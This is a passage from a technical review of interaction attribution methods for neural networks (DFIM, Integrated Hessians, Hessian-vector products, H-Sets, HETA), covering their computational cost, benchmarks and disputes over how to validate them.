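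A second experiment used real binding data for GATA1, GATA2 and TAL1 in a line of human blood cells. GATA1 and TAL1 are known to bind together. A network with five convolutional layers learned to separate sequences of 1,000 base pairs around their binding sites from other accessible DNA. Greenside and colleagues then mutated GATA1 motifs and measured the change at TAL1 motifs, grouping the pairs by distance:

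| Distance between motifs | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Under 20 base pairs | 13,004 |
| 20–50 | 18,898 |
| 50–100 | 28,684 |
| 100–200 | 211,154 |

Pairs less than 20 base pairs apart had significantly higher scores than pairs in every other group (p < 10⁻¹⁶). With so many pairs, even a small difference could produce a p-value this low, so it does not measure how much stronger the close interactions were. Some pairs as far as 70 base pairs apart also interacted strongly. This fits a separate study of genetic variation, in which changes to GATA1 motifs affected TAL1 binding up to 75 base pairs away. Mutating TAL1 instead gave a similar distribution of scores.

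Greenside and colleagues also applied DFIM to a network that predicts how strongly the yeast protein Cbf1 binds, given the five nucleotides on either side of its core motif. They averaged the absolute scores over the 5,000 sequences with the strongest binding. A T just before the core interacted strongly with an A just after it, which an earlier analysis of the same network had also found. Among the 5,000 weakest binders, all interactions were weak.

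### Comparisons with attention

Ullah and Ben-Hur (2021) introduced a competing method, SATORI, in *A self-attention model for inferring cooperativity between regulatory features*. It uses networks with an attention layer, which assigns a weight to every pair of positions, and treats high weights as signs of interaction. They also computed DFIM's score in the same framework, using IG for attribution. SATORI found 12 of DFIM's top 15 interactions in the TAL1 and GATA data, 14 of 15 in human promoters and all 15 in the plant *Arabidopsis*. However, both methods matched network filters to known motifs in the same way, so they could share errors.

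*A comprehensive evaluation of self-attention for detecting regulatory feature interactions* (Jabeen and Ben-Hur, 2026) compared the methods on harder simulated data with known interactions. Each data set had 40, 60 or 80 interacting pairs among 20 to 30 transcription factors. Positive sequences contained three interacting pairs, with the two motifs of each pair 8 to 15 base pairs apart. Negative sequences contained one to three motifs from the same pool, at least 40 base pairs apart.

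When trained with a penalty that concentrates attention on few positions, SATORI recovered the interactions more accurately than DFIM. It was also over 100 times faster on a deeper network. On the human promoter and *Arabidopsis* chromatin data, DFIM was too slow to run on the deeper networks.

The comparison has some limits:

- Ben-Hur co-developed SATORI, and the DFIM code came from the SATORI project, whose published version uses IG rather than DeepLIFT.
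- Jabeen and Ben-Hur chose the strength of the penalty by how well SATORI recovered interactions in a separate simulated data set.
- SATORI's own accuracy was modest. On the data with 60 pairs, its basic version had an F1 score of 0.33. This score combines the share of reported interactions that are real with the share of real ones found, and its maximum is 1.
- SATORI needs a network with a suitable attention layer, while DFIM can explain existing networks without one.

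### Choosing the mutation and the attribution method

The score depends on the replacement value. For x₁x₂ at (1,1), setting x₂ to 0 gives D₁₂ = 0.5, but setting it to 0.5 gives 0.25. Janizek and colleagues consider DFIM suitable for inputs with only a few discrete values. Users can also apply it to continuous features, but they then have to choose a replacement value and report it with the score.

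A mutation can also create a new binding site. In *Uncovering the Mechanistic Landscape of Regulatory DNA with Deep Learning*, Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues found a single mutation that turned an activating motif into a binding site for a repressor. A DFIM score for such a mutation would combine the loss of the old motif with the effect of the new one. Replacing a motif with average nucleotide frequencies avoids this, but the resulting input is not a real DNA sequence, and the network may not have been trained on anything like it. Tomaz da Silva and colleagues predicted contacts in RNA molecules better with their language models when they substituted real nucleotides than when they masked them.

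Mutating one position at a time can miss joint effects. In the promoter of the human gene *PIK3R3*, Seitz and colleagues found two mutations that had little effect separately but together created a new motif and reversed the predicted direction of transcription. Their method, SEAM, can find such combinations because it typically computes attributions for 100,000 randomly mutated versions of a sequence and groups similar results.

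DFIM scores depend on the attribution method as much as on the mutation. In the version of exclusive-or with flat corners, the slopes are zero at all four binary inputs. DFIM based on slopes multiplied by inputs therefore gives zero for every mutation from one of these inputs to another, while DFIM based on IG gives −1 in both directions at (1,1). Greenside and colleagues recommend comparing several attribution methods and trusting the scores only for sequences that an accurate network classifies correctly.

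## Keeping the computation affordable

Integrated Gradients (IG) takes one gradient per path point, whereas a full Integrated Hessians (IH) matrix takes one Hessian per path point. For a model with d features, each Hessian takes d calculations, each requiring a few times as much compute as a gradient. With 500 features and 50 path points, IG takes 50 gradients and IH takes 25,000 Hessian calculations. But users rarely need every cell of the matrix, and coarser questions take much less compute to answer.

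### Multiplying by the Hessian without building it

The basic tool is the **Hessian-vector product** Hv, where H is the Hessian and v is any vector. It is the rate at which the gradient changes as the input moves in the direction v. If v is 1 for feature i and 0 for all other features, the product is row i of the Hessian.

A program can compute the product without knowing H, because

Hv = ∇(∇f · v)

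The gradient times v is a single number, and automatic differentiation can find the gradient of any single number. In PyTorch, a widely used software framework, *Why HVP, not full H* does this in three steps:

1. Compute the gradient and keep a record of the calculation.
2. Multiply the gradient by v and add up the results.
3. Differentiate this sum.

For f = 2x₁ + 3x₁x₂, the gradient is (2 + 3x₂, 3x₁). With v = (1, 0), step 2 gives 2 + 3x₂, whose gradient is (0, 3), the first row of the Hessian.

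The steps above use two backward passes. A forward pass, from input to output, can also compute how fast each intermediate value changes as the input moves in the direction v. Combining one such forward pass with one backward pass gives the same product, and in theory takes less memory because the program does not have to store the intermediate results of the gradient calculation.

Dagréou, Ablin and colleagues (2024) measured the time and memory needed to compute Hessian-vector products for an image network (ResNet-34), an image transformer (ViT) and a language model (BERT) in their ICLR blog post, *How to compute Hessian-vector products?* Overall, a product took two to four times as long as a gradient and used two to three times as much memory. A newer benchmark, curvlinops' *Benchmarking linear operators*, covers only a small network on a CPU.

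| Benchmark | Networks | Time for a product, relative to a gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Dagréou and colleagues, JAX | ResNet-34, ViT, BERT | 2 to 3 |
| Dagréou and colleagues, PyTorch 2.1 | ViT, BERT | 4 to 5 |
| curvlinops, PyTorch 2.11 | Small network | 3.1, or 2.5 when compiled |

Dagréou and colleagues suspect that the PyTorch results were slow because the software was still at an early stage and they could not compile it. In the curvlinops benchmark, a product used only 8% more memory than a gradient, but the test was so small that the software's fixed memory use may make up most of both totals. Both benchmarks took derivatives with respect to the network's weights. The ratios for input features should be similar because the calculation runs through the same layers, but neither benchmark measured them.

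### One product for a whole group

One product per path point is enough for one row of the IH matrix. It is also enough for the combined row of a whole group of features. Let Δ_G equal Δ for the features in a group G and 0 for all others. Multiplying the Hessian by Δ_G adds up the group's rows, each already scaled by its Δᵢ. For a feature j outside the group,

Σ Γᵢⱼ (over i in G) = Δⱼ · ∫₀¹ (−u ln u) · [H(x' + uΔ) Δ_G]ⱼ du

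For a feature inside the group, the program also adds the slope term from the formula for Γⱼⱼ. This gives exactly the same numbers as computing every cell and then adding them up.

Features 1 and 2 can be treated as a group in x₁x₂x₃, evaluated at (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline. At path position u, every off-diagonal entry of the Hessian is u, so multiplying the Hessian by (1, 1, 0) gives (u, u, 2u). With the IH weights, the entry for the group and feature 3 is 2/9, the sum of two pair entries of 1/9. The group's self term is 4/9, which includes the interaction between its two members.

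Text benefits most from this, because each word or part of a word (a token) enters the network as a long vector. For 30 tokens with 768 numbers each, the model has 23,040 input features:

| | Full Hessian | One product per token |
|---|---|---|
| Products per path point | 23,040 | 30 |
| Products for 50 path points | 1,152,000 | 1,500 |
| Storage per path point, single precision | 2.1 GB | 2.8 MB |

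Both methods produce the same 30 × 30 matrix of token interactions. Each Hessian-vector product takes as much computation as two to four gradients, so even the faster method needs the equivalent of 3,000 to 6,000 gradients, compared with 50 for IG.

Several other shortcuts reduce the work further:

- Features that equal their baseline value need no product, such as the 44 drugs that a sample in the leukaemia study did not receive.
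- The last group needs no product. Its pair entries follow from symmetry, and subtracting them from the group's IG score gives its self term. The cost is that the completeness check no longer covers that row.
- With only two groups, such as a question and the passage it refers to, a single product per path point therefore gives the whole matrix.

Feature i's combined interaction with all the other features is φᵢ − Γᵢᵢ. Computing this requires only the diagonal of the Hessian, which a program can estimate by filling v with random signs, +1 or −1. Multiplying entry i of the product Hv by vᵢ gives Hᵢᵢ plus the other entries in row i, each with a random sign. Those other entries average to zero over many draws, but their size determines the noise, so strong interactions make the estimate less reliable. For the exclusive-or polynomial, each draw gives +2 or −2, while the true diagonal entry is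 0.

### How many path points to use

Janizek and colleagues found that fewer than 300 points were enough for the cells to add up approximately in every problem they tried, and that about 50 were often enough. Larger models, inputs with more features, and ReLU networks whose ReLUs are replaced with a sharp SoftPlus generally need more points.

The way of choosing the points matters as much as their number. For x₁x₂ at (1,1) with a zero baseline, the correct pair entry is 0.25:

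| Method | Number of points | Typical error in the pair entry |
|---|---|---|
| Grid for the double integral | 49 (7 × 7) | 31% too high |
| Random draws of s and t | 50 | 12% (standard error) |
| Midpoints with the weights −u ln u | 10 | 0.8% too high |

This function is unusually smooth, and ten midpoints will not always be enough for less smooth ones. But a user who follows the advice to take about 50 points should not arrange them in a 7 × 7 grid.

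The completeness error, which is the gap between the sum of all cells and f(x) − f(x'), shows when to stop adding points. Computing it does not require the full matrix. Multiplying the Hessian by the whole of Δ gives all the row sums at once, so a single product per path point is enough to test convergence:

1. Take ten midpoints, and compute the gradient and the product HΔ at each one.
2. Combine them with the IH weights to get the row sums, using the exact interval weights for the slopes.
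3. Compare each row sum with the feature's IG score, and the total with f(x) − f(x').
4. If the error is too large, triple the number of points and repeat.
5. When the error is small enough, compute the products for the individual groups at the same points.

Tripling the number of intervals is better than doubling it because the old midpoints remain midpoints, which they would not after doubling, so the program can reuse the derivatives it computed there.

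The test can miss errors that cancel across the cells of a row, so it is worth recomputing one group with three times as many points. A percentage error is also meaningless when the output hardly changes, as in exclusive-or at (1,1), so the error there should be small compared with the largest cells.

### How the cost compares with other methods

Janizek and colleagues timed Integrated Hessians (IH) and several other methods on networks with five layers of 128 SoftPlus units and 5, 50 or 500 input features. Each method had to score every pair of features for 1,000 inputs. As the number of features grew, IH became faster than several methods that evaluate the model separately for each pair. They approximated the Shapley interaction index using 200 random samples, but with 500 features the calculation did not finish. They estimated that it would have taken 1,000 hours, or about an hour per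 input.

A rough count of model evaluations explains the pattern. According to Dagréou and colleagues, a Hessian-vector product in theory takes about as much computation as four evaluations, so IH with 50 path points takes the equivalent of about 200·d evaluations for d features. The pair detector of Tsang and colleagues computes two second differences per pair, which takes d² + d + 2 evaluations in total if the program stores and reuses outputs. The exact Shapley interaction and Shapley-Taylor indices require the model's output for each of the 2^d groups of features.

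| Features | IH, 50 path points | Pair detector | Exact Shapley-based index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 32 | 32 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 2,552 | about 10¹⁵ |
| 500 | 100,000 | 250,502 | about 10¹⁵⁰ |

IH needs less computation than the pair detector above about 200 features. With 11 features or fewer, the exact Shapley-based indices need less computation than IH. The same applies to groups of features. For example, a user who divides a text into ten sentences can compute the exact Shapley-Taylor index for them with 1,024 evaluations.

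Janizek and colleagues give higher counts of k·d² passes for IH with k path points and 2^d · d² for the Shapley-based indices. Neither needs the full factor of d², because one Hessian-vector product gives a whole row of the Hessian, and the Shapley-based indices can use the same 2^d model outputs for all pairs. The estimate of 1,000 hours also depends on the sampling method, since a sampler that uses each model output for many pairs would be faster.

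The timing study did not include convolutional networks or transformers. Janizek and colleagues attribute much of IH's speed to graphics processors (GPUs), which can compute many rows of the Hessian in parallel. This works well for small networks. In a large transformer, a single pass may use the whole GPU, in which case the rows have to be computed one after another.

### Images

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. Its Hessian has 2.3 × 10¹⁰ entries and takes up 91 GB in single precision. With 50 path points, computing the full Integrated Hessians matrix would require 7.5 million Hessian-vector products.

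Grouping the image's pixels into 196 square patches reduces the work to 9,800 products. But a patch may cut across objects, and positive and negative interactions within a patch can cancel.

H-Sets, the method of Mehrotra and colleagues, instead uses the Hessian to decide which pixels belong together. It computes only selected rows, and only at the input itself:

1. Divide the image into regions with Segment Anything, a general-purpose segmentation model.
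2. Find the pixel with the highest IG score that lies in one of the regions.
3. Compute that pixel's row of the Hessian, and add every pixel whose entry exceeds a threshold to the set.
4. Repeat from the newly added pixels until the set reaches its maximum size, which is 2,000 features for ordinary photographs.
5. Start again in another region, until there are five sets.
6. Score each set by a separate method that uses only first derivatives.

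Mehrotra and colleagues use the Hessian only for detection because it can understate interactions where the output is flat. To compute the scores, they choose random subsets of each set and measure how steeply the output changes when only the pixel values in the subset vary. They average the absolute value of this slope along the path from baseline to input.

The resulting scores are not interaction scores in the sense of IH. Mehrotra and colleagues describe them as estimates of Harsanyi dividends, which correspond to the pure interactions of a decomposition. Calculating Harsanyi dividends involves subtracting the effects of smaller groups, but their formula only adds positive terms, so even the additive function x₁ + x₂ would get a positive score for the set of both features. They also state that the scores add up to at most f(x) − f(x'), which cannot hold when f(x) is less than f(x'), because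 the scores are never negative. The detection step keeps only entries above a positive threshold, so it ignores negative interactions such as the one in exclusive-or.

As heat maps of important regions, the results are good. Mehrotra and colleagues measured faithfulness by replacing the highest-scoring pixels and recording how much the classifier's accuracy fell, so a higher value is better. They compared H-Sets with IG and with MoXI, a method based on Shapley interactions between image patches, among others. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the results were:

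| Network | Faithfulness: IG | MoXI | H-Sets | Seconds per image: IG | MoXI | H-Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| ResNet | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 16.4 | 16.1 |
| DenseNet | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 18.0 | 17.2 |
| MobileNet | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 10.0 | 46.5 |

H-Sets was the most faithful method for all four networks and on a data set of bird photographs, where its lead over IG was only 0.02 to 0.05. On VGG, it took about 180 times as long as IG. A full IH matrix would take far longer. If IG used 50 path points in this test, computing the matrix's 7.5 million products at the same speed would take between 11 and 22 hours per image.

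It is unclear how much of the advantage comes from second derivatives. IG itself contributes a lot, since starting from random pixels instead of those with the highest IG scores lowered faithfulness for ResNet from 0.26 to 0.17. Changing the Hessian threshold from 0.1 to 0.8 made little difference on MobileNet. Smaller sets may be preferable because they need fewer Hessian rows, and lowering the maximum from 2,000 features to 250 raised faithfulness on MobileNet from 0.37 to 0.42. The number of sets matters less for speed. On VGG with bird photographs, one set took 15.8 seconds and nine took 35.6, about 2.5 seconds for each additional set.

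Mehrotra and colleagues tested H-Sets only on convolutional networks. They consider it difficult to extend the method to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of tokens.

### Large language models

Large language models make the number of features a problem again. A prompt of 500 tokens, each represented by 4,096 numbers, has about 2 million input features, and its Hessian would take up 17 TB. Computing one Hessian-vector product per token at each of 50 path points requires 25,000 products, and each must be computed through a model with billions of weights. Grouping the tokens into 20 sentences reduces this to 1,000 products. The method also needs the model's gradients, which companies generally do not provide for models available only over the internet.

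Another obstacle is the software that makes transformers fast. An attention layer compares every token with every other, producing an N × N table of scores for N tokens. FlashAttention and similar programs, known as fused kernels, compute this table in small tiles in the GPU's fastest memory and never store all of it. *FlashBoB* (Givans, Crawshaw and Liu, 2026) reports that FlashAttention supports the forward pass and the first backward pass, but not differentiating the backward pass, which a Hessian-vector product requires.

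In PyTorch, this appears as an error message that a derivative "is not implemented". In the forum thread *2nd derivative for attn is not working*, a user reports that the same transformer code worked in version 1.13 but failed in version 2.1. In *RuntimeError*, another user describes a similar error when computing Hessian-vector products for a GPT model. Users can avoid the error by writing the attention layer with ordinary matrix operations or by switching PyTorch to its slower "math" version of attention. Both methods store the full table of scores, which is fine for a sentence of 30 tokens but a problem for long documents.

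Fused kernels with second derivatives now exist as separate packages. *JVP Flash Attention* (Morehead, 2025) offers one that replaces PyTorch's attention function. For 128 tokens without a mask, it took 0.46 milliseconds and 4.1 MB, compared with 0.61 milliseconds and 16.5 MB for the "math" version. It does not support dropout inside attention, and in Morehead's half-precision tests it failed the accuracy check for two short sequences with one type of mask. These limits are a reason for users to compare it with ordinary attention on their own model first.

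FlashBoB, which Givans and colleagues published in September 2026, is designed for much longer texts. Differentiating the softmax in attention a second time requires two additional sums for each row of the table. One sum depends on the other, so a straightforward program would have to go through the table four times. Givans and colleagues show that simple corrections at the end can account for both sums, which reduces this to two passes. For a single attention layer on a GPU with 80 GB of memory, they found:

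| Method | Sequence length |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PyTorch operations | Out of memory at 8,192 tokens |
| Earlier specialised kernels (GradMem) | Out of memory at 16,384 tokens |
| FlashBoB | Runs at 262,144 tokens |

In complete models, including GPT-2 and Pythia, the kernel made second-order calculations 1.6 to 3.8 times faster than the best exact alternative that fitted in memory. Givans and colleagues tested the kernel for training, but derivatives with respect to input features pass through the same attention layers. The kernel speeds up each product but doesn't reduce the number of products, so long texts still need grouping.

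Methods that use only gradients work with any fused kernel. SmoothHess and Deep Feature Interaction Maps are two examples. IH can also avoid second derivatives by approximating each product with two gradients:

Hv ≈ [∇f(x + εv) − ∇f(x − εv)] / (2ε)

The step ε has to be small, so the two gradients are nearly equal. Large models often run in 16-bit formats that keep only two or three significant digits. The difference between the gradients could then be mostly rounding error, so single precision is safer.

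Second derivatives have been used to explain language models, but not yet to produce a matrix of pairwise interactions. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) gives each token in a prompt one score for its influence on the next token. The score combines the flow of attention, the change in the prediction when the token is masked, and a curvature term computed from products of the Hessian with vectors of random signs.

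They tested HETA on 2,000 paragraphs, each of which joined an irrelevant story to a science passage that answered a question. The test score was the attribution to the relevant evidence minus the attribution to the story:

| Language model | IG | ReAgent, the best competitor | HETA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | −0.34 | 3.60 | 4.80 |
| LLaMA | −0.28 | 3.78 | 5.10 |
| Phi-3 | −0.41 | 3.35 | 4.25 |
| Qwen2.5 | −0.31 | 3.50 | 4.65 |

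HETA did best on all four models, but the reported numbers do not fit the stated definition. HETA's scores are never negative, and Pramanik and colleagues scale them to sum to one, so the difference could not exceed 1. The table also reports results for all three parts combined, so it does not show what the second derivatives add.

For each token, HETA multiplies the Hessian by a random vector that is nonzero only for that token, then keeps only the part of the product that belongs to the same token. It discards the rest, which describes how the token interacts with every other token in the prompt, so the curvature term does not measure interactions between tokens.

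## Testing whether the interaction scores are right

An interaction matrix can mislead in several ways. The program may contain an error, the scores may depend more on the input than on what the network learned, or the credit may go to the wrong pair. No single test catches all of these. From cheap to costly, the main tests are:

| Test | What it needs | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
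|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness and convergence | More path points | Programming errors and too few path points | Whether the right pair got the credit |
| Random weights and shuffled labels | An untrained network and one extra training run | Scores that ignore what the network learned | Whether the scores are correct |
| Planted interactions | Simulated data and a network trained on them | Wrong rankings, signs and sizes | Whether the method works as well on the real model |
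| Outside data | Measurements the model has never seen | Whether the interaction exists in the world | Whether the model or the method is at fault if they disagree |

### What completeness leaves open

Comparing the row sums of an Integrated Hessians (IH) matrix with the Integrated Gradients (IG) scores reveals little about whether the pair scores are right. Someone could fill the pair entries with random numbers, choose each self term so that its row adds up to the IG score, and pass every completeness check.

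Comparing a pair entry with the second difference, as for the function (x₁ − x₂)⁴, tests the pair itself.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

A score that explains a trained network should be different for a network that has learned nothing. Janizek and colleagues tested this with five independent, normally distributed features. The label was the sum of all ten pairwise products, with coefficients between 1 and 10, and a small tanh network learned it almost perfectly. They then computed IH for two other networks, one with random weights and one trained on shuffled labels. Both sets of interaction scores had a rank correlation of 0 with the scores from the original network.

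The result shows that IH depends on what the network learned, but an incorrect method could pass the same test. For example, the product of two IG scores, φᵢ·φⱼ, would probably pass because IG scores also depend on training. But it would give nonzero interaction scores for a purely additive model, which has no interactions.

Users who repeat the test should keep the signs of the scores. Every pair's score contains the factor ΔᵢΔⱼ, which is the same for all three networks. When users rank pairs by absolute score, those with large differences from the baseline tend to come first in every network, so the rankings can correlate positively even for unrelated networks.

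### The remove-and-retrain benchmark

Remove and Retrain, an existing benchmark for single-feature scores, deletes the features that a method ranks highest, retrains the model and measures how much its performance falls. Janizek and colleagues had to adapt it for interactions, because deleting two features removes their separate effects along with their interaction. In x₁ + x₂ + 0.1·x₃x₄, for example, deleting x₁ and x₂ lowers performance more than deleting x₃ and x₄, although only x₃ and x₄ interact.

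They therefore simulated data with known interactions and removed the interactions from the label:

1. Draw 10 independent features from a standard normal distribution.
2. Choose 20 of the 45 possible pairs at random, and give them random weights that sum to 1.
3. Compute the label as the weighted sum of one function of each pair. The five versions of the benchmark use the product, the maximum, the minimum, tanh(xᵢ + xⱼ) and cos(xᵢ + xⱼ).
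4. Train a network with three layers of 64 ReLU units. It explained over 99% of the variance in the label.
5. In each sample, take the pair with the highest interaction score and multiply its term in the label by random noise with mean 0 and variance 1.
6. Retrain the network five times, measure the error on held-out data, and continue with the next pair.

The noise makes a term unpredictable, and larger terms add more error, so a method that finds the largest terms first raises the error fastest.

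On all five functions, IH beat all four heuristic methods: the Hessian at the input, Neural Interaction Detection, Contextual Decomposition (which splits a network's activity layer by layer) and ArchDetect, the pair detector of Tsang and colleagues. IH performed about as well as the Shapley interaction index and the Shapley-Taylor index. The choice of baseline also affected how well IH did.

Some of these results follow from the definitions. If the label is a sum of weighted pairwise products and the network has learned it exactly, a pair with weight w has a Shapley-Taylor score of w·ΔᵢΔⱼ and an IH pair total of half that. Both methods therefore rank the pairs in the same order. The Shapley interaction index equals the Shapley-Taylor index here because the label contains no interactions among three or more features.

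ArchDetect divides the second difference by the distances that the two features have moved and squares the result, which leaves the squared weight, w². A pair with weight 0.1 and values 2 and 2 contributes 0.4 to the label, and a pair with weight 0.2 and values 0.1 and 0.1 contributes only 0.002, but ArchDetect scores them 0.01 and 0.04. The Hessian at the input, which equals w, also ranks the second pair higher. Both methods measure the strength of an interaction per unit of change, whereas the benchmark tests whether a method finds the terms that contribute most to a particular label. Neural Interaction Detection was at a disadvantage because it produces one ranking for the whole data set, so Janizek and colleagues had to remove the same pair from every sample.

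The benchmark also treats each term as entirely an interaction, although every function except the product includes separate effects of each feature. For example, at (2, −2) with a zero baseline, the maximum is 2, and changing the first feature alone already produces this value. The second difference and the IH pair entry are both zero, yet the benchmark counts the pair as a large interaction.

Finally, the benchmark tests only the ranking, so it cannot show whether IH's scores have the right size. Multiplying every score by ten would not change the result. The networks were also small. The true interactions involved only pairs, so the benchmark cannot show how well IH handles interactions among three or more features.

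### Independent tests with known interactions

Gao and Sun included IH in a benchmark for their own method, LENS, in November 2026. LENS averages the model's predictions over a grid of values for two features, then subtracts what each feature does alone. The benchmark used twelve functions with known interactions and 32 random seeds. The results for neural networks, and for ArchDetect's published software, were:

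| Method | Share of true pairs in the top 15 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| LENS | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| ArchDetect | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Neural Interaction Detection | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Average precision scores the whole ranking, with a maximum of 1. The result is good evidence for IH because Gao and Sun had no reason to favour it. However, their network used SoftPlus activations, so the result does not test the replacement of ReLU.

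Even planted interactions can be weak or absent. Ten of the twelve functions come from an older benchmark that labels two features as interacting whenever they appear in the same term. Gao and Sun computed the interaction strength of the 104 pairs labeled this way and found that 40 had a strength below 2% of the function's standard deviation, including two with no interaction.

A good ranking also doesn't show where in the list the real interactions end. A fitted network has at least a slight interaction for nearly every pair of features, because it also fits noise. Gao and Sun trained pairs of smooth networks on separate samples from a function of 50 features with no interactions. On average, 403 of the 1,225 feature pairs passed a test that required the second network to reproduce a pattern from the first but set no absolute minimum size. These patterns were typically only about 0.16% of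 the spread of the predictions. Requiring at least 2% removed nearly all of them, but this threshold also misses real interactions that are weak.

*Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) addresses false discoveries more directly. Its method, Diamond, adds a dummy copy of every feature to the training data. The copies have the same correlations as the real features but carry no further information about the outcome. Any pair that includes a copy is therefore a false interaction, and the number of such pairs above a cutoff shows roughly how many false pairs of real features to expect.

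This comparison failed with raw scores from Expected Hessians, the version of IH that averages over many baselines. Pairs of individually important features that did not interact tended to score higher than random pairs. Chen and colleagues corrected this by predicting each pair's score from the importance of its two features and keeping only the remainder. On ten simulated functions with 30 features, the correction kept the expected share of false discoveries below their target of 20%, and it also worked with IH.

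An additive model's pair entries are exactly zero, so the false interactions must come from numerical error or from the network, which only approximates an additive function. Gao and Sun observed something similar in tree-based models, where small parts of two features' nonlinear individual effects ended up in the interaction between them. Diamond's correction doesn't fully solve this problem. When Gao and Sun ran Diamond with a neural network on 50 features without interactions, it still reported at least one pair in 65% of runs.

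Testing a method on the true function, before training any network, separates these two sources of error. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) does this and also checks the sign of each interaction and the size of false interactions. A Shapley-based score, k-SII, found all the interacting pairs and gave the correct sign 97.6% of the time. The comparison does not include IH, but users can test IH the same way on any smooth function whose interactions they can calculate by hand.

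### Formal languages and grammar

IH did less well in tests on sequences of symbols. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, trained small networks to distinguish well-formed strings from corrupted ones. In one language, the first two symbols had to be identical and the rest were random. In another, two kinds of brackets had to be correctly nested. The networks reached 100% accuracy, so they must have learned the rules.

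The test score measures how highly a method ranks the correct partner of each symbol. It is 1 if the correct partner always comes first and about 0.5 for random scores. Jumelet and Zuidema also tested RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model, on English sentences. There, they treated a word's parent in the grammatical structure as its correct partner.

| Task | Baseline | IH | Shapley-Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|
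| Identical first symbols | Zeros | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| | Well-formed strings | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Corrupted strings | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Nested brackets | Zeros | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| | The other kind of bracket | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| | Well-formed strings | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| | Corrupted strings | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| English sentences | Zeros | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| | Padding | 0.52 | 0.71 |

IH was clearly less reliable than Shapley-Taylor overall. Jumelet and Zuidema conclude that IH consistently fails to find the correct interactions, which is too strong for the first language, where IH was perfect with one baseline. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) reports the same finding, so it isn't a separate test.

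Counting cases explains part of the difference between baselines in the first language, which has three symbols, a, b and c. For an input that starts with aa, a corrupted baseline starts with ab, ac, ba, ca, bc or cb. The first four match the input in one position, so the pair entry for the first two positions is zero. With bc or cb, the second difference equals the gap D between the outputs for accepted and rejected strings. Well-formed baselines start with aa, bb or cc. Starting with aa gives zero, but with bb or cc, changing either symbol alone breaks the rule, so the second difference is 2D. The average is therefore 4D/3 for well-formed baselines and D/3 for corrupted ones, which makes the signal four times stronger for well-formed baselines.

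But the Shapley-Taylor index found the pair even with corrupted baselines, so the weaker signal can't be the whole explanation. IH also depends on how the network behaves between two symbols, where it has seen no training data. This may be why IH does worse here than on continuous features.

The English results are harder to interpret because combining words that are not directly linked in the grammar may improve a network's predictions. A low score therefore does not prove that the method is wrong.

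### The dispute over ArchAttribute

Tsang and colleagues raise a different objection to IH, arguing that the importance of an interaction is not the same as its attribution. In the phrase "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", IH gives positive scores to pairs of negative adjectives. A reader could take this to mean that "bad" and "awful" together make the review more positive.

Their alternative, ArchAttribute, measures the effect of moving a group of features from baseline to input while all others stay at the baseline:

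A(I) = f(x_I) − f(x')

Suppose "bad" and "awful" each lower the output by 3 alone, and together they lower it by 4. ArchAttribute correctly gives the pair −4, because it measures their joint effect. The second difference is also correct at −4 + 3 + 3 = +2, because the joint effect is 2 less negative than the sum of the separate effects.

Tsang and colleagues compared the methods on BERT, using human ratings of how positive or negative phrases are. They considered only the highest and lowest 10% of each method's scores. For images, they measured how well the scores identified the segments that belonged to the predicted class.

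| Method | Correlation with phrase ratings | Accuracy on image segments (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| ArchAttribute | 0.836 | 0.919 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.737 | 0.786 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.286 | 0.626 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.128 | Not tested |

IH was tested only on pairs of features and has no results for images. The phrase ratings do not measure interactions. If a model just added up the sentiment of each word, a correct interaction score would be zero for every phrase and could not correlate with the ratings. IG does almost as well as ArchAttribute on this test by adding up the scores of single words, even though it has no pair scores.

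Janizek and colleagues reply that ArchAttribute is a group Shapley value, the Shapley value of a group treated as a single player. Their proof relies on Tsang and colleagues forming the groups so that features in different groups do not interact. Adding a group then changes the output by the same amount whatever the other features are, so the average change over all orders equals A(I). Janizek and colleagues therefore compared IH with ArchDetect, which does measure interactions.

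The proof depends on the groups being independent. For example, if features 1 and 2 form a group in x₁x₂x₃, evaluated at (1,1,1) with a zero baseline, ArchAttribute gives the group 0, but its group Shapley value is 1/2. ArchAttribute gives 0 because the output stays at zero without feature 3. In practice, Tsang and colleagues form groups from a few of the strongest pairs, so weaker interactions between groups can remain.

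The reply is right on its main point, that the low correlation of 0.128 does not show that IH measures interactions badly. But Tsang and colleagues are right that an interaction score is a poor summary of what a phrase contributes. IH can also provide that summary, because the sum of all IH cells within a group equals the group's ArchAttribute score if the group does not interact with any feature outside it. In the example with "bad" and "awful", the two self terms and the pair total add up to −4. Comparing this sum with the phrase ratings would have been a fairer test.

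Tsang and colleagues also tested how well the methods detect interactions in four simulated functions of 40 features. On a sum of products, IH and ArchDetect both ranked the pairs perfectly. The other three functions were logical conditions that jump between −1 and 1, so IH did not apply to them. ArchDetect also ranked the pairs in these perfectly, but Tsang and colleagues had designed the functions to suit the two settings in which ArchDetect looks for interactions.

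### The output scale can create interactions

The stacked adjectives also show that interaction scores can depend on whether a user explains the logit or the probability. The sigmoid that converts a logit into a probability flattens near 0 and 1, which can produce interactions in the probability even when the logit has none.

Suppose that the baseline is a phrase without its two negative adjectives, and that its logit for a positive review is 0. Adding either adjective lowers the logit by 2, whether or not the other is present.

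| Output | Neither adjective | One | Both | Second difference | IH pair entry | Each IH self term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0 | −2 | −4 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Probability | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.07 | −0.31 |

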